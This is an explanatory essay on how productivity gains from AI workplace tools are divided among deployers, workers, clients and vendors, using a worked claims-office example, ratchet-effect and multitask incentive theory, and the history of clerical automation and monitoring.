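# Who captures productivity gains from AI, and how deployers' incentives diverge from those of workers and clients

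## What a productivity gain is and who can receive it

A productivity gain is an increase in the output an organisation gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. It can come from a machine, a better arrangement of the work, or software that does part of a task. Economists measure output per hour of labour (labour productivity) or relative to all inputs combined (total factor productivity). Neither measure shows who benefits. The time a tool saves can benefit workers through a shorter day, an easier pace or higher pay, the organisation through profit, clients through lower prices or better service, and the tool's seller through fees.

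The organisation that buys the tool usually makes that choice, and its interests do not always match those of the people who use the tool or depend on the results. This is why people have long complained that labour-saving devices increase the amount of work each person must do without making anyone less busy. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between workplaces.

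### A claims office buys a tool

An imaginary insurer employs ten clerks in its claims office. Each works eight hours a day and spends 30 minutes on a file, so each finishes 16 files a day and the office finishes 160. A software company then sells the insurer an AI tool that reads the documents and drafts the decision letter. The time per file falls by 20%, to 24 minutes.

The insurer is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the tool to use and sets its purpose. The software company is the *vendor*. The clerks are *workers*, and the policyholders waiting for their money are *clients*. A *user* is anyone who types or speaks to the AI system. In this case the users are clerks, but policyholders would be users too if the insurer also offered the tool through a chat window on its website.

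When a file takes 24 minutes instead of 30, a clerk can handle twenty in an eight-hour day instead of sixteen, so a 20% cut in time allows 25% more output. That gain is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain in most experiments in real workplaces at 15–30%. The insurer can use the gain to have ten clerks handle 200 files a day, have eight clerks handle the old 160, or send all ten home after 6.4 hours with the 160 done.

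To compare these choices in dollars, suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour, premiums bring in $20 for handling each claim, and the vendor charges $1 a file.

| Choice | Files a day | Clerk-hours | Income | Wages | Vendor's fee | Left for other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 160 | 80 | $3,200 | $2,400 | – | $800 |
| Ten clerks, more files | 200 | 80 | $4,000 | $2,400 | $200 | $1,400 |
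| Eight clerks, same files | 160 | 64 | $3,200 | $1,920 | $160 | $1,120 |
| Ten clerks, 6.4 hours, same daily pay | 160 | 64 | $3,200 | $2,400 | $160 | $640 |

Handling more files seems best for the insurer, but only if the 40 extra claims a day come from policies that bring in new premiums. Clearing a backlog would shorten the wait for clients but bring the insurer no new money.

With eight clerks, the insurer has $320 a day more than before. It can keep that as profit, charge $2 less for handling each claim, or pay the remaining clerks $5 more an hour. The two clerks who left have lost $480 a day between them, which is the amount the insurer saves in wages. If they find other work, the economy has gained 16 hours of labour a day. If they don't, most of the insurer's gain is a transfer from them.

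The short day at full pay gives the clerks all of the saved time and raises their hourly pay to $37.50. It also leaves the insurer $160 a day worse off than without the tool, since it pays the vendor and saves nothing on wages. If the insurer keeps hourly pay at $30 instead, each clerk takes home $192 a day rather than $240, giving up $48 in wages for the free time. An insurer that considers only its margin will not choose the short day at full pay without pressure to do so. Under both of the other choices, each clerk handles 20 files a day instead of 16.

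The clerks could also keep the eight-hour day and the 16 files and spend the six minutes saved on each file rechecking refusals or telephoning claimants, so that clients receive the gain as better service. Or they could work less hard, or the gain could be divided among several of these uses.

A method called surplus accounting puts all this in general form. Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah (2014), in *Generation and Distribution of Total Factor Productivity Gains in US Industries*, write it as an identity:

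$$\sum_j p_j\,dy_j-\sum_i w_i\,dx_i=-\sum_j y_j\,dp_j+\sum_i x_i\,dw_i$$

*y* stands for the quantities sold at prices *p*, *x* for the inputs bought at prices *w*, and *d* for a change between two dates. The left side is the gain, measured as extra output minus extra input, both at the old prices. The right side is how that gain is distributed, through lower prices to customers or higher payments to inputs, with profit counted as the payment to one more input. In the short-day case, the office uses 16 fewer hours ($480) and buys $160 of software, a gain of $320. The clerks receive $7.50 more for each of 64 hours, or $480, and the insurer loses $160, so the right side also totals $320, as the equation requires.

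In such accounts, a productivity gain can go to customers, employees, suppliers, lenders, shareholders and the state. The AI vendor is a supplier. Its first fee counts as the cost of a new input, but if it later raises the fee, it takes a share of the gain.

In the identity, the lost wages of dismissed clerks appear on the left side as part of the gain, rather than as a loss to the clerks. The identity also has no entry for effort, so if the clerks had reached 20 files a day by skipping their breaks, without any tool, the books would still show a productivity gain.

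### What decides the split

The clerks' pay depends largely on what they could do instead. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025), a review of employers' power over wages, describes the core of the theory as a mapping from workers' outside options to their pay. An outside option is whatever a worker could leave for, usually another job. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) names three sources of employers' power over pay: the time and trouble of finding another job, workers' differing tastes for particular workplaces, and a shortage of rival employers.

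British cotton weavers gained from the automation of spinning, then lost from the automation of weaving. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and weaving by hand at home paid well from about 1780 to 1800. Then the power loom automated weaving, and handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. In cash terms, they went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to earning 25% less, according to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Factories grew too slowly to hire many of them, and the law banned collective bargaining.

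Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Employers hire according to how much one more worker would add, and a tool can raise average output per worker while lowering that amount. The claims office has only 160 files to handle, so if output per clerk rises to 20, eight clerks can handle them all and a ninth would add nothing.

So it matters whether demand will bring in more files. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) models the effect of demand on employment in a competitive industry. Let *A* be output per worker and *D(p)* the quantity that customers buy at price *p*. Employment is then *L = D(p)/A*. If price falls in step with labour cost, a 1% rise in *A* changes employment by (ε − 1)%, where ε, the price elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which sales grow when price falls by 1%. Jobs grow if ε is above 1 and shrink if it is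 below. Elasticity tends to fall as customers' needs are met, since people who already have plenty of shirts buy few more when shirts get cheaper. Bessen estimates that in the United States it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

The claims office faces a harder test than the formula suggests, because labour is only part of its price. The tool saves $3 of labour per file and costs $1, so the insurer can take $2 off a $20 charge, or 10%. Keeping all ten clerks busy takes 25% more files, which requires an elasticity above 2. That seems unlikely, because cheaper claims processing would lead to few extra accidents. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) also reports a simulation in which jobs are at risk at higher elasticities than Bessen suggests. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage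 points at an elasticity of 1.5 and by 0.7 points at 4.0, though AI did about a third of the work in both cases. Much of the difference from Bessen is probably because he assumes that technology mostly assists workers, while the simulation lets firms fill their posts with AI.

Competition among deployers determines how much of a productivity gain reaches clients as lower prices. An insurer that alone has an AI tool can leave its prices unchanged and keep the savings, but if every insurer has the tool, any of them can undercut the rest. A review by RBB Economics for the UK Office of Fair Trading notes that pass-through to prices can differ greatly depending on whether a cost change affects one firm or the whole market. Consistent with this, Muehlegger and Sweeney's *Passthrough of Own and Rival Cost Shocks* separated firm-specific, regional and industry-wide cost changes in American oil refining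 and found pass-through ranging from near zero to complete. A vendor that sells its tool to every insurer therefore puts downward pressure on premiums.

Who receives the gain also depends on who sets the target. If the clerks decide how many files make a day's work, they keep the saved minutes until they choose to give them up. If the tool logs the time spent on every file, a manager who reads the log knows how much work to ask for. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that technologies that make monitoring easier can shift gains from workers to firms even if they have no other effect. The handloom weavers seem to have valued this kind of control. They had set their own hours at home, and some resisted better-paid factory work partly because they would lose that freedom.

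### How much firms share with workers

It is hard to measure how much of their gains firms pass on, because firms that do well differ from others in many ways. Kline, Petkova and colleagues addressed this problem in *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019) by using US patent office decisions. They linked 9,732 first-time patent applicants, with a median of 17 workers, to tax records. Within the same technical field and year, they compared firms whose application the examiner initially allowed with those initially rejected. The two groups had been on similar paths before the decision, so it works somewhat like a lottery.

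Most patents are worth little, and the less promising ones had no detectable effect. A patent allowance in the top fifth by predicted value raised a firm's surplus (wages plus earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker per year and pay by about $3,700. Kline and colleagues estimate that workers received 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus, with a 90% confidence interval from 10 to 57 cents.

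Workers' shares varied widely around this average. Those who had been at the firm since the patent application and stayed got about 61 cents per dollar, while new hires and workers in the bottom three quarters of the firm's pay scale got no detectable rise. Kline and colleagues interpret this as firms paying to keep the people who would be expensive to lose, since replacing one of them cost roughly a new hire's annual earnings. That is discouraging for the claims clerks, because a tool that takes over part of what an experienced clerk knows could make that clerk cheaper to replace. There may also be less profit to share, because a patent keeps competitors out for years, whereas the insurer's rivals can buy the same software next month.

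Studies of ordinary changes in firms' performance find less sharing. *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (Card, Cardoso and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research that matches workers to their employers and found elasticities of 0.05 to 0.15, meaning that wages rise by 0.5% to 1.5% when value added per worker (roughly, sales minus purchased inputs) rises by 10%. In the claims office, daily income per clerk after the vendor's fee rises from $320 to $380, whether ten clerks handle more files or eight handle the same number. At those elasticities, a clerk earning $240 a day would get between $2 and $7 of the extra $60. At the patent study's 29 cents per dollar, the clerk would get about $17.

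Wage rules affect how much of a gain firms share with workers. *Wage-Setting Constraints and Firm Responses to Demand Shocks* (Bhuller, Delgado-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) estimates elasticities of 0.072 in Colombia, 0.090 in Portugal and 0.192 in Norway. Within each country, sharing was 34% to 48% smaller at firms bound by a minimum wage or a collective agreement. *When do employers share?* (Bassier and Budlender, 2025) found that South African firms held at a binding minimum wage kept their productivity gains, with no rise in pay or employment. Wage floors can still benefit workers, since the floor may already have lifted their pay above what the firm would have chosen, but a clerk on the minimum wage should expect little extra pay from a new tool.

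IÉSEG's *Who profits from productivity gains?* summarises surplus accounts for 63 American industries from 1987 to 2012, in which employees received 49% of the gains, firms 39% as profits and suppliers 12%. But the earlier working paper by Boussemart and colleagues reports that top earners captured most of the employees' share, and that pay in an industry was unrelated to that industry's own productivity growth. Where productivity grew fast, the gains went mainly to customers and firms. In car making, customers received 94% and employees 4%. Workers seem to benefit from productivity gains mostly through overall economic growth and as customers, and rather little from raising their own output.

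### How to test the claim about targets

The claim to test is that efficiency tools raise throughput targets instead of easing workloads. A throughput target is the amount of output per hour, day or month that an employer requires or rewards. In the claims office, the old target was 16 files. If the target is still 16 a year after the tool arrives, and the clerks use the spare 96 minutes as they like, the claim is wrong for that office. If the target is 18, the deployer and the clerks have split the saved time. If it is 20, the deployer has taken all of it and the clerks are as busy as before, perhaps with a harder mix of work if the tool does the typing and leaves them the disputes. A target above 20 requires more extra work than the clerks can do in the time saved.

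The target alone can mislead, so it has to be read alongside hours, pace, pay per file and staffing. Hours show whether clerks finish within the working day or take files home. If breaks and the gaps between files get shorter and clerks make more decisions per hour, the work has intensified even if the working day hasn't lengthened. Pay per file was $15. At 20 files and an unchanged wage, it falls to $12, while a clerk whose pay rose by a quarter has a higher target but still earns $15 per file. Staffing matters because everyone's load rises, without any announcement, when retirements shrink the office to eight clerks.

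Error rates and service quality show how policyholders were affected. Fewer wrong refusals and faster payments would mean that policyholders had received part of the gain, whatever happened to the clerks. If more appeals succeeded, some of the measured gain would be work shifted onto policyholders.

Higher output alone is weak evidence that clerks are working harder, since a good tool could let a clerk do 20 files with less strain than 16 used to take. A fair test also needs a comparison with similar offices that did not get the tool, because targets rise for other reasons. Workers also react to being observed. Those who expect a good month to raise the next month's target (the ratchet effect) may hide the time they save, and a reward for file counts can draw effort away from careful reading (the multitask problem).

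Extra work that a clerk chooses to do is different from a target that management imposes. A clerk with six spare minutes may open another file out of interest, ambition or habit, and may end the week more tired than before the tool came. That work is voluntary if a clerk who stops at 16 faces no consequences, whereas a warning or a pay cut shows that there is a target, written or not. Bonuses, league tables and the fear of being next on a redundancy list fall somewhere between the two, and judging them requires evidence about pay rules and dismissals as well as about how people say they feel. The distinction affects the remedy, because withdrawing a quota does nothing for a clerk who was never working to it.

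## Why workers hide output when targets can be raised

Workers have a reason to hide how fast they can work if they expect a faster pace to raise their target. Workshops that paid piece rates, a fixed sum for each unit a worker made, gave them good grounds for expecting this. IZA World of Labor's *The rise and fall of piecework* describes piece rates and hourly wages as the two dominant ways of paying manufacturing workers from the 18th century until the last third of the 20th.

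### Slow work in the piece-rate shop

Frederick Winslow Taylor was an American engineer known for timing each movement of a job with a stopwatch. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he called deliberate slow work, or "soldiering", the greatest evil afflicting the working people of England and America. He attributed some of it to a natural liking for an easy pace. He considered "systematic soldiering" more serious, because workers who had thought carefully about their own interests did it mainly to keep employers from learning how fast the work could go.

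Taylor explained that employers settle on the most they think a given class of worker should earn in a day. Suppose that is $2, and a man makes 20 pieces at 10 cents each. He speeds up to 30 pieces and earns $3, until the employer notices and cuts the rate to under 7 cents a piece. He and everyone else on the job now have to make 30 pieces to earn the $2 they used to get for 20. Taylor wrote that after two or three such cuts, a worker becomes grimly determined to prevent another. Older workers taught new ones the same lesson and put pressure on anyone who set a record.

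Some of these workers also held back the output of their machines when a large increase would have taken no extra effort. This matters for any efficiency tool, because laziness can't have been the motive. Fear of a price cut would explain it, as would fear for jobs, which Taylor dismissed as a fallacy. He pointed to shoemaking, where machinery had made shoes so cheap that the industry employed relatively more people than before. The workers had a better case than he allowed, since Bessen found that demand for cotton, steel and cars later did much less to create jobs.

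Taylor was promoting a remedy, so his account is not neutral. He wanted managers to time every job themselves, set the daily task and pay well for meeting it. By his figures, firms that did so doubled output per worker on average and paid 30% to 100% more than their neighbours. If those figures are right, labour cost per piece fell by 35% where firms paid 30% more and did not change where they paid double. Timing the jobs also gave employers the information workers had been withholding about how fast the work could be done.

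*Restriction of output among unorganized workers* (Mathewson, 1931) documented the practice among people who had no union, although Taylor had blamed unions for much of it. In one American machine shop of the 1940s, operators kept to an agreed ceiling they called the "bogey", and they also worked slowly on jobs that paid too little to be worth the effort. Only the ceiling fits Taylor's explanation that workers hide how much they can produce because they fear rate cuts. A promise not to cut rates wouldn't raise output on jobs where workers idle because the rate is already too low.

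### The choice in numbers

Suppose a clerk in a British claims office works an eight-hour day, takes 60 minutes per file, and has a quota of eight files a day. Each file beyond the quota earns a £10 bonus. A new tool cuts the time per file to 40 minutes, so the clerk can now finish 12 a day, and only the clerk knows this. The job lasts two days, and the employer can reset the quota after the first.

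A clerk who reveals the gain does four extra files on the first day and earns a £40 bonus. The employer then raises the quota to 12, so the clerk gets neither a bonus nor spare time on the second day. A clerk who hides the gain stops at eight files and has 2 hours 40 minutes free on both days.

| Choice | Files over two days | Bonus | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the gain | 16 | £0 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
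| Reveal it, and the quota rises to 12 | 24 | £40 | None |
| Reveal it, and the quota stays at 8 | 24 | £80 | None |

A clerk who reveals the gain gives up 5 hours 20 minutes of free time, which earns £40, or £7.50 an hour, if the quota rises and £15 an hour if it stays fixed. Clerks who value an hour of free time at between those two figures would willingly do the extra files if they could count on the quota staying at eight, and they hide the gain only because they can't.

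Hiding output becomes more attractive the longer a worker expects to stay in the job. If the clerk expects to stay for ten days and can earn the £40 bonus only on the first, the bonus given up for each hour of free time falls to £1.50. If the employer takes only half the gain, by raising the quota to 10, the clerk can still earn a £20 bonus on the second day, and the amount given up over two days rises to £11.25 an hour.

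Hiding can also cost the employer a lot. Suppose each extra file is worth £20 to the insurer and every clerk values free time at less than £15 an hour. If the insurer could credibly promise not to raise the quota, it would get eight extra files from each clerk, worth £160, for £80, a gain of £80 per clerk. Without the promise, it gains £120 from each clerk who reveals the productivity gain and nothing from each one who hides it. The promise is therefore more profitable unless at least two-thirds of the clerks would have revealed the gain anyway.

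The example treats spare time at a desk as real free time, which probably overstates the benefit of hiding output. Taylor timed an energetic labourer who walked to and from work at three to four miles an hour but slowed to about one when returning with an empty wheelbarrow. The effort of going slowly tired him out. A clerk who has to spend 2 hours 40 minutes pretending to read may value that time at well under £7.50 an hour.

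### The general model

The theory owes a good deal to the study of planned economies, where a factory that beat its plan could expect a harder plan the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a firm that weighs today's reward against tougher targets over many periods. In a simplified version, output in period *t* is *y* and the target is *q*, and the employer sets the next target by the rule

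$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\lambda\,(y_t-q_t)$$

Here λ is the share of any overshoot that the employer adds to the target. The worker receives *b* for each unit above target and loses *b* for each unit below. If later output doesn't change, one extra unit today raises the next target by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and so on in shrinking steps. For a worker who discounts the future at a rate *r* per period, those later losses add up to *b*λ/(*r* + λ), so the extra unit is really worth only

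$$b\,\frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

If the bonus is £10 per file, the worker's discount rate is 10% and the employer raises the target by half of every overshoot, an extra file is worth £1.67 to the worker. If the employer never adjusts the target, λ is zero and the file is worth the full £10. A worker who may soon leave discounts the future more heavily. At a discount rate of 100%, with the target still rising by half of every overshoot, the file is worth £6.67. Temporary staff should therefore be less inclined to hide what they can do.

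Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, proved that no bonus or other pay scheme can stop a worker from restricting output when the worker knows something about the job that the firm doesn't, the firm can't observe effort, and neither side can commit to future behaviour. In the claims office, the insurer would have to pay £64 on the first day instead of £40 to persuade a clerk who values time at £12 an hour to reveal the gain. But a clerk whom the tool had barely helped could then rush through four extra files, collect the £64 and quit before the quota rose.

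Employers find it hard in practice to commit to leaving targets alone. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that contracts are costly to write and contingencies hard to foresee, so organisations leave decisions to somebody's discretion, and that person can use whatever the other side has revealed. Employers need not be acting in bad faith when they raise a target. When new equipment arrives, nobody yet knows what a reasonable day's output is, and it is sensible to revise the standard with experience, but the revision falls hardest on the workers who provided the information.

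### What tests have found

Hidden output is hard to prove because an observer rarely knows how much a worker could have done. To address this, Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, recruited people at Texas Tech University to stuff real fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. A comparison group earned 20 cents an envelope throughout, so it had no reason to hold back. It averaged 34.6 envelopes per person in the first period and 44.7 in the second, as people got better at the job.

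In another group, people also started at 20 cents but knew that their own rate would halve in the second period if they completed more than 29 envelopes in the first. A worker with average ability would earn $14.74 over the two periods by stopping at 29 and $11.39 by working at full speed. Cardella and Depew found significant holding back in this group and found that it lowered later output, probably because people who stuffed fewer envelopes got less practice.

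The experimenters announced the pay cut in advance, so the result shows how people respond to a ratchet they know is coming, not how often employers impose one. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner and more mixed. Cardella and Depew's review covers a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer (2015) at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period when low output could win them a higher piece rate. Macartney (2016) found drops in student performance consistent with teachers holding back to keep future bonus targets low, but Allen and Lueck (1999) saw little sign of a ratchet in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers.

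A laboratory study by Chaudhuri (1998) also found little restriction of output, and most participants openly showed how productive they were. But the people playing the employer seldom raised the quota after seeing high output, so workers had little to gain from hiding their productivity.

A rising target is also not always a penalty. Among managers surveyed every year from 2011 to 2019, targets rose after good performance, but the managers tended to find the next target easier to meet. In the claims office, too, 10 files at 40 minutes each are less work than eight at 60.

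### Why rewarding speed can drive out quality

In the examples so far, the employer can count everything that matters. But claims work also involves care, which a count of files doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when one person has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them.

In the simplest version, a clerk divides attention between speed, *s*, which the employer measures, and care, *q*, which nobody measures. Pay is a fixed wage β plus α for each unit of speed. The personal cost of working, *C*, depends only on total attention, so the clerk chooses *s* and *q* to make the following as large as possible:

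$$\beta+\alpha s-C(s+q)$$

Moving a minute from care to speed takes the clerk no extra effort and raises their pay. So for any positive α, the clerk moves every minute to speed. A larger bonus increases the clerk's total attention, but all of it goes to speed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus because they don't mind it, or even enjoy it. Suppose a clerk willingly works six hours a day, and the value of the work is *s* × *q*, where *s* is the hours spent on speed and *q* the hours spent on care. Fast work with no care is then worthless. On a flat wage, the clerk will willingly split the time evenly if asked, and the value is 3 × 3 = 9. If a speed bonus leads the clerk to work eight hours and spend them all on speed, the value is 8 × 0 = 0. When the unmeasured part of a job is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the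 worker doesn't mind risk.

Most jobs are less extreme, because speed and care compete only partly for a person's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula covers these cases too. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, and where some of both kinds of effort remains, the best bonus for speed is

$$\alpha=B_s-B_q\,\frac{C_{sq}}{C_{qq}}$$

*B* with a subscript is the value to the employer of a little more speed or care, and the fraction is the amount of care the clerk gives up for each extra unit of speed. If speed is worth £10 a unit, care is worth £15 and each unit of speed displaces 0.4 units of care, the best bonus is £4 per unit of speed. If it displaces 0.8 units, the best bonus is −£2, so the employer should penalise speed. If working faster makes careful work easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be more than £10. The right reward therefore depends partly on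 how a tool is built. A tool that shows the clerk the relevant policy passage while drafting the letter may support both speed and care, while one that only drafts faster may not.

The values in this formula are the employer's. If a wrong refusal costs the policyholder £500 and the insurer almost nothing, the insurer will put a low value on care and choose a large speed bonus, which is the correct choice for the insurer.

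Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why homeowners rarely write penalties for lateness into remodelling contracts, even though delays cause them a lot of trouble. Commercial buyers do use them, because their projects are more standardised and they can specify and check quality. The model also gives a reason to split jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. In the claims office, one clerk could draft letters for a bonus while a colleague on a flat wage checked the refusals.

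The history of factory pay fits this reasoning fairly well. *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* attributes the decline of piece rates to a shift toward more varied goods and stricter standards, with the same workers doing some tasks that are easy to observe and others that are not. Direct tests have given mixed results, though, and piece rates have not always damaged quality. This may be because workers care about doing a job properly, or suspect that the employer can check more than it admits. Newer measures can still count the wrong thing. For example, staff can meet a quota for how often they use an AI tool without doing better work.

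### The football makers of Sialkot

Paying workers by the piece can turn them against a tool even when nobody is threatening to raise a target. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2015) studied this among football manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan, in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. Cutters make the 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons of a traditional ball from sheets of artificial leather, wasting some of each sheet. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a less wasteful way to cut the pieces and gave it to a random selection of firms.

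*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports that take-up was still low after 15 months, even though nearly all the firms stood to gain. The researchers suspected that the pay system was the cause. Firms typically paid cutters and printers by the piece, with no reward for saving material. The new method slowed them down at first, so cutters would earn less while the owner kept the savings. Workers resisted in various ways, including by misleading owners about the technology's value.

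To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues returned to the firms that had received the technology. In some of them, they offered one cutter and one printer a lump sum of about a month's wages if they could show the owner that they could use the new method competently. The offer significantly increased adoption, although the sum was small for the firm. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports that the other possible causes of slow adoption the researchers examined, including employee and manager ability, firm size and output quality, had no systematic relationship with adoption.

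This is closer to the multitask problem than to the ratchet, because the cutters were paid only for speed and the tool improved something else. They weren't concealing how fast they could work. But the experiment shows that workers who expect to lose from a tool can also keep its benefits from their employer, and that a modest share of the gain may be enough to change their minds. The incentive worked as a single payment for a single demonstration, so nobody had to trust a promise about future rates.

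### When the theory predicts no ratchet

An employer can remove the reason for hiding output by making a promise about pay that workers believe. *When Piece Rates Work* describes how this happened in Lancashire cotton spinning, where employers and workers negotiated lists that fixed the standard rate for each kind of work and gave spinners a share of the gains from technical change. Community standards enforced the bargain, under which firms did not cut rates and workers did not hold back. This cooperation did not come naturally to the industry, since Huberman (2011), in *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*, found from the 1810 to 1840 records of M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester spinning firm, that it had difficulty getting more effort out of its workers.

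Carmichael and MacLeod (2000) argue in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* that competition makes piece-rate cuts inevitable, so workers keep good ideas to themselves. They also argue that firms sheltered from competition can sometimes use piece rates and still win cooperation. Besides the Lancashire spinners, they cite Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment that has long paid by the piece. Lincoln's policy was not to cut a rate merely because a worker was earning a lot, though it could set a new rate when the production method changed.

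That exception matters here because a new tool is a change of method. A rule like Lincoln's protects a worker who gets faster through skill or effort, but it would let the insurer set a new quota on the day the software arrived. Cardella and Depew also list ways employers can get around a promise without openly breaking it, such as hiring new workers at a lower rate, moving existing workers to other jobs, or reclassifying the work. A promise that covered tools would have to specify how the two sides will divide gains from new equipment, as the Lancashire lists did.

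Competition can also discourage workers from hiding output. In an experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), which Cardella and Depew summarise, many able workers chose low output at first to avoid a worse deal later. This behaviour almost disappeared when the experimenters made either firms compete for workers or workers compete for jobs. An employer who imposes a worse deal on a worker known to be good may lose that worker to a rival, and a worker who holds back may lose the job to someone who doesn't.

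The two findings probably seem to conflict because they concern different kinds of secret. If a fast clerk reveals personal skill, other insurers will want to hire that clerk, and their offers protect the clerk's pay. If the clerk reveals only that the software does a file in 40 minutes, rivals have no reason to pay more, because any clerk with the same software can do as well. Competition among insurers then pushes down prices and the rate per file. On this reading, competition for workers protects pay much less when the gain comes from a tool that anyone can buy.

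Whether workers hold back also depends on whether the employer judges output individually or by group. Cardella and Depew put some of their envelope stuffers in groups of seven and told them that everyone's rate would halve if four or more passed 29 envelopes. Restriction mostly disappeared, because each person could work at full speed and hope that the others would hold back. It returned when the groups had three minutes to talk in private before starting. Setting targets from a whole department's output might therefore reveal hidden gains, but only where workers can't easily agree to hold back, and colleagues in an office usually can.

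Finally, workers can't hide how fast they can work if the employer already knows. Taylor observed that employers rarely took drastic steps to speed up a job without a record proving how fast someone could do it. With software that logs the time spent on each file, the insurer has that record from the first morning. Holding back would no longer deceive the insurer, so clerks lose nothing by working at full speed, and the ratchet effect in the economists' sense disappears. The insurer may still raise the quota to 12, and the clerks would not even have the £40.

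## Office machines and clerical work from 1900 to the 1990s

Employers began counting typists' keystrokes or lines in the early 1900s, long before offices had computers, using devices attached to the typewriters, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study by a research agency of the US Congress. Clock-driven stamps recorded when a clerk received and returned each batch of papers. With frequent readings like these, employers could see a clerk's best hour as well as the day's total, which made it harder for clerks to hide how much more they could do.

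### Typing pools, punched cards and word processors

A trained typist could produce words two or three times as fast as a clerk with a pen. Large firms later gathered typists into pools that typed for anyone in the building instead of for one manager. Pooling left typists with only typing to do, which made lines per hour a much better measure of their work than it was for secretaries, who also answered the telephone and kept a diary.

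William Henry Leffingwell, an American consultant, brought Taylor's methods into the office. He timed clerical tasks, rearranged desks and papers to shorten movements, and set output standards. Like Taylor, he was selling a method, and one of his articles from 1916 was titled *This Plan More Than Doubled Our Typists' Output*. Another recommended posting each clerk's figures "to excite the emulation of others". He also calculated that the clerks of one large office could walk 50,000 miles a year to fetch drinking water. Moving the fountain closer saves that walk without requiring anyone to type faster, but the clerk also loses a break from the desk.

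The number of American clerical workers grew even as office machines got faster, from 5 million in 1940 to 20 million in 1980, or from one employee in ten to one in five. Scientific management created some of this work, because managers who planned every job in a factory needed records of each one. So part of the clerks' extra output went into more paperwork, and it is hard to tell how much of that reached customers as cheaper or better goods.

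Punched-card machines, first used on a large scale in the US census of 1890, sped up sorting and adding. An operator keyed each record as a pattern of holes in a card, and machines then sorted and totalled the cards by the thousand. Keying became the slowest step, and it was easy to measure in cards or keystrokes per hour.

When offices began using computers in the 1950s, people still had to key in the data. Ida Hoos, an American sociologist, studied offices in the San Francisco area during this change and found that about five clerical jobs disappeared for each one the computer created (*Automation in the Office*, 1961). Many of the new jobs were in keypunching, which was monotonous, closely supervised and unlikely to lead to better jobs. Her ratio applies to the departments she studied, not to the country as a whole, where clerical employment kept growing.

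The word processors of the 1960s and 1970s let a typist correct an error without retyping the page. Many firms responded by moving secretaries into word-processing centres, which were typing pools with newer equipment. The machines could count the lines typed. They also made redrafting faster, so managers could use up the time saved by asking for more drafts.

### Braverman's deskilling thesis and its critics

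Harry Braverman, a metalworker who became a publisher, gave the best-known account of these changes in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers first learn how skilled workers do a job, then decide how it should be done and leave workers to carry out the instructions. Managers can then divide the job into narrow tasks and hire lower-paid workers for most of them.

This division saves employers money even if nobody works faster. Suppose a clerk earning $30 an hour spends half the day on accounts and half on filing that someone else would do for $15 an hour. Giving the filing to that person cuts the average hourly wage to $22.50 with no change in output. Braverman thought offices had divided work as factories had, and pointed out that by 1971 full-time clerical workers in the United States typically earned less than workers in any blue-collar category.

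The pay comparison is weaker than it looks because clerks around 1900 were often men with prospects of promotion, while by 1971 most were women, whom employers paid less in nearly every occupation. For many women, an office job was also better than factory work or domestic service. Andrew Friedman argued in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that managers sometimes do better by giving workers discretion, especially those whose cooperation they need. In *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), Paul Attewell examined clerical work in insurance and found little support for a general loss of skill. The Office of Technology Assessment took the middle position that new machines also create occupations that need new skills, though these occupations can later become less skilled too.

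Braverman seems to have identified a real incentive but wrote as if employers always act on it. Whether they do depends on how much they lose when the person doing a task can't see the rest of the job.

### What the 1987 report found

By the 1980s, office machines could count a clerk's work as the clerk did it. Data-entry systems counted keystrokes, telephone systems timed calls, and insurers' software tallied each examiner's claims while calculating the payments. Employers sometimes began monitoring workers without having planned to. One Midwestern bank installed a recorder to check how quickly its computers responded, and managers who received the reports began using them to time individual employees.

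An employer turns a count of work into a quota by comparing it with a standard. At one health insurer, an employee's report for a week in October 1984 listed 482 claim decisions of one type, at a standard time of 2 minutes 47 seconds each. These decisions gave the employee 22.4 "earned hours", and smaller tasks brought the week's total to 32.0. The insurer could then divide each person's earned hours by their hours available for measured work to get a percentage. Consultants recommended setting standards so that most trained staff would score 85% to 100%.

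Other standards were set with little regard for how long the work took. A travel company divided the revenue it wanted from each branch by the average sale to set a standard of 50 transactions per agent per week, far more than its agents had been completing.

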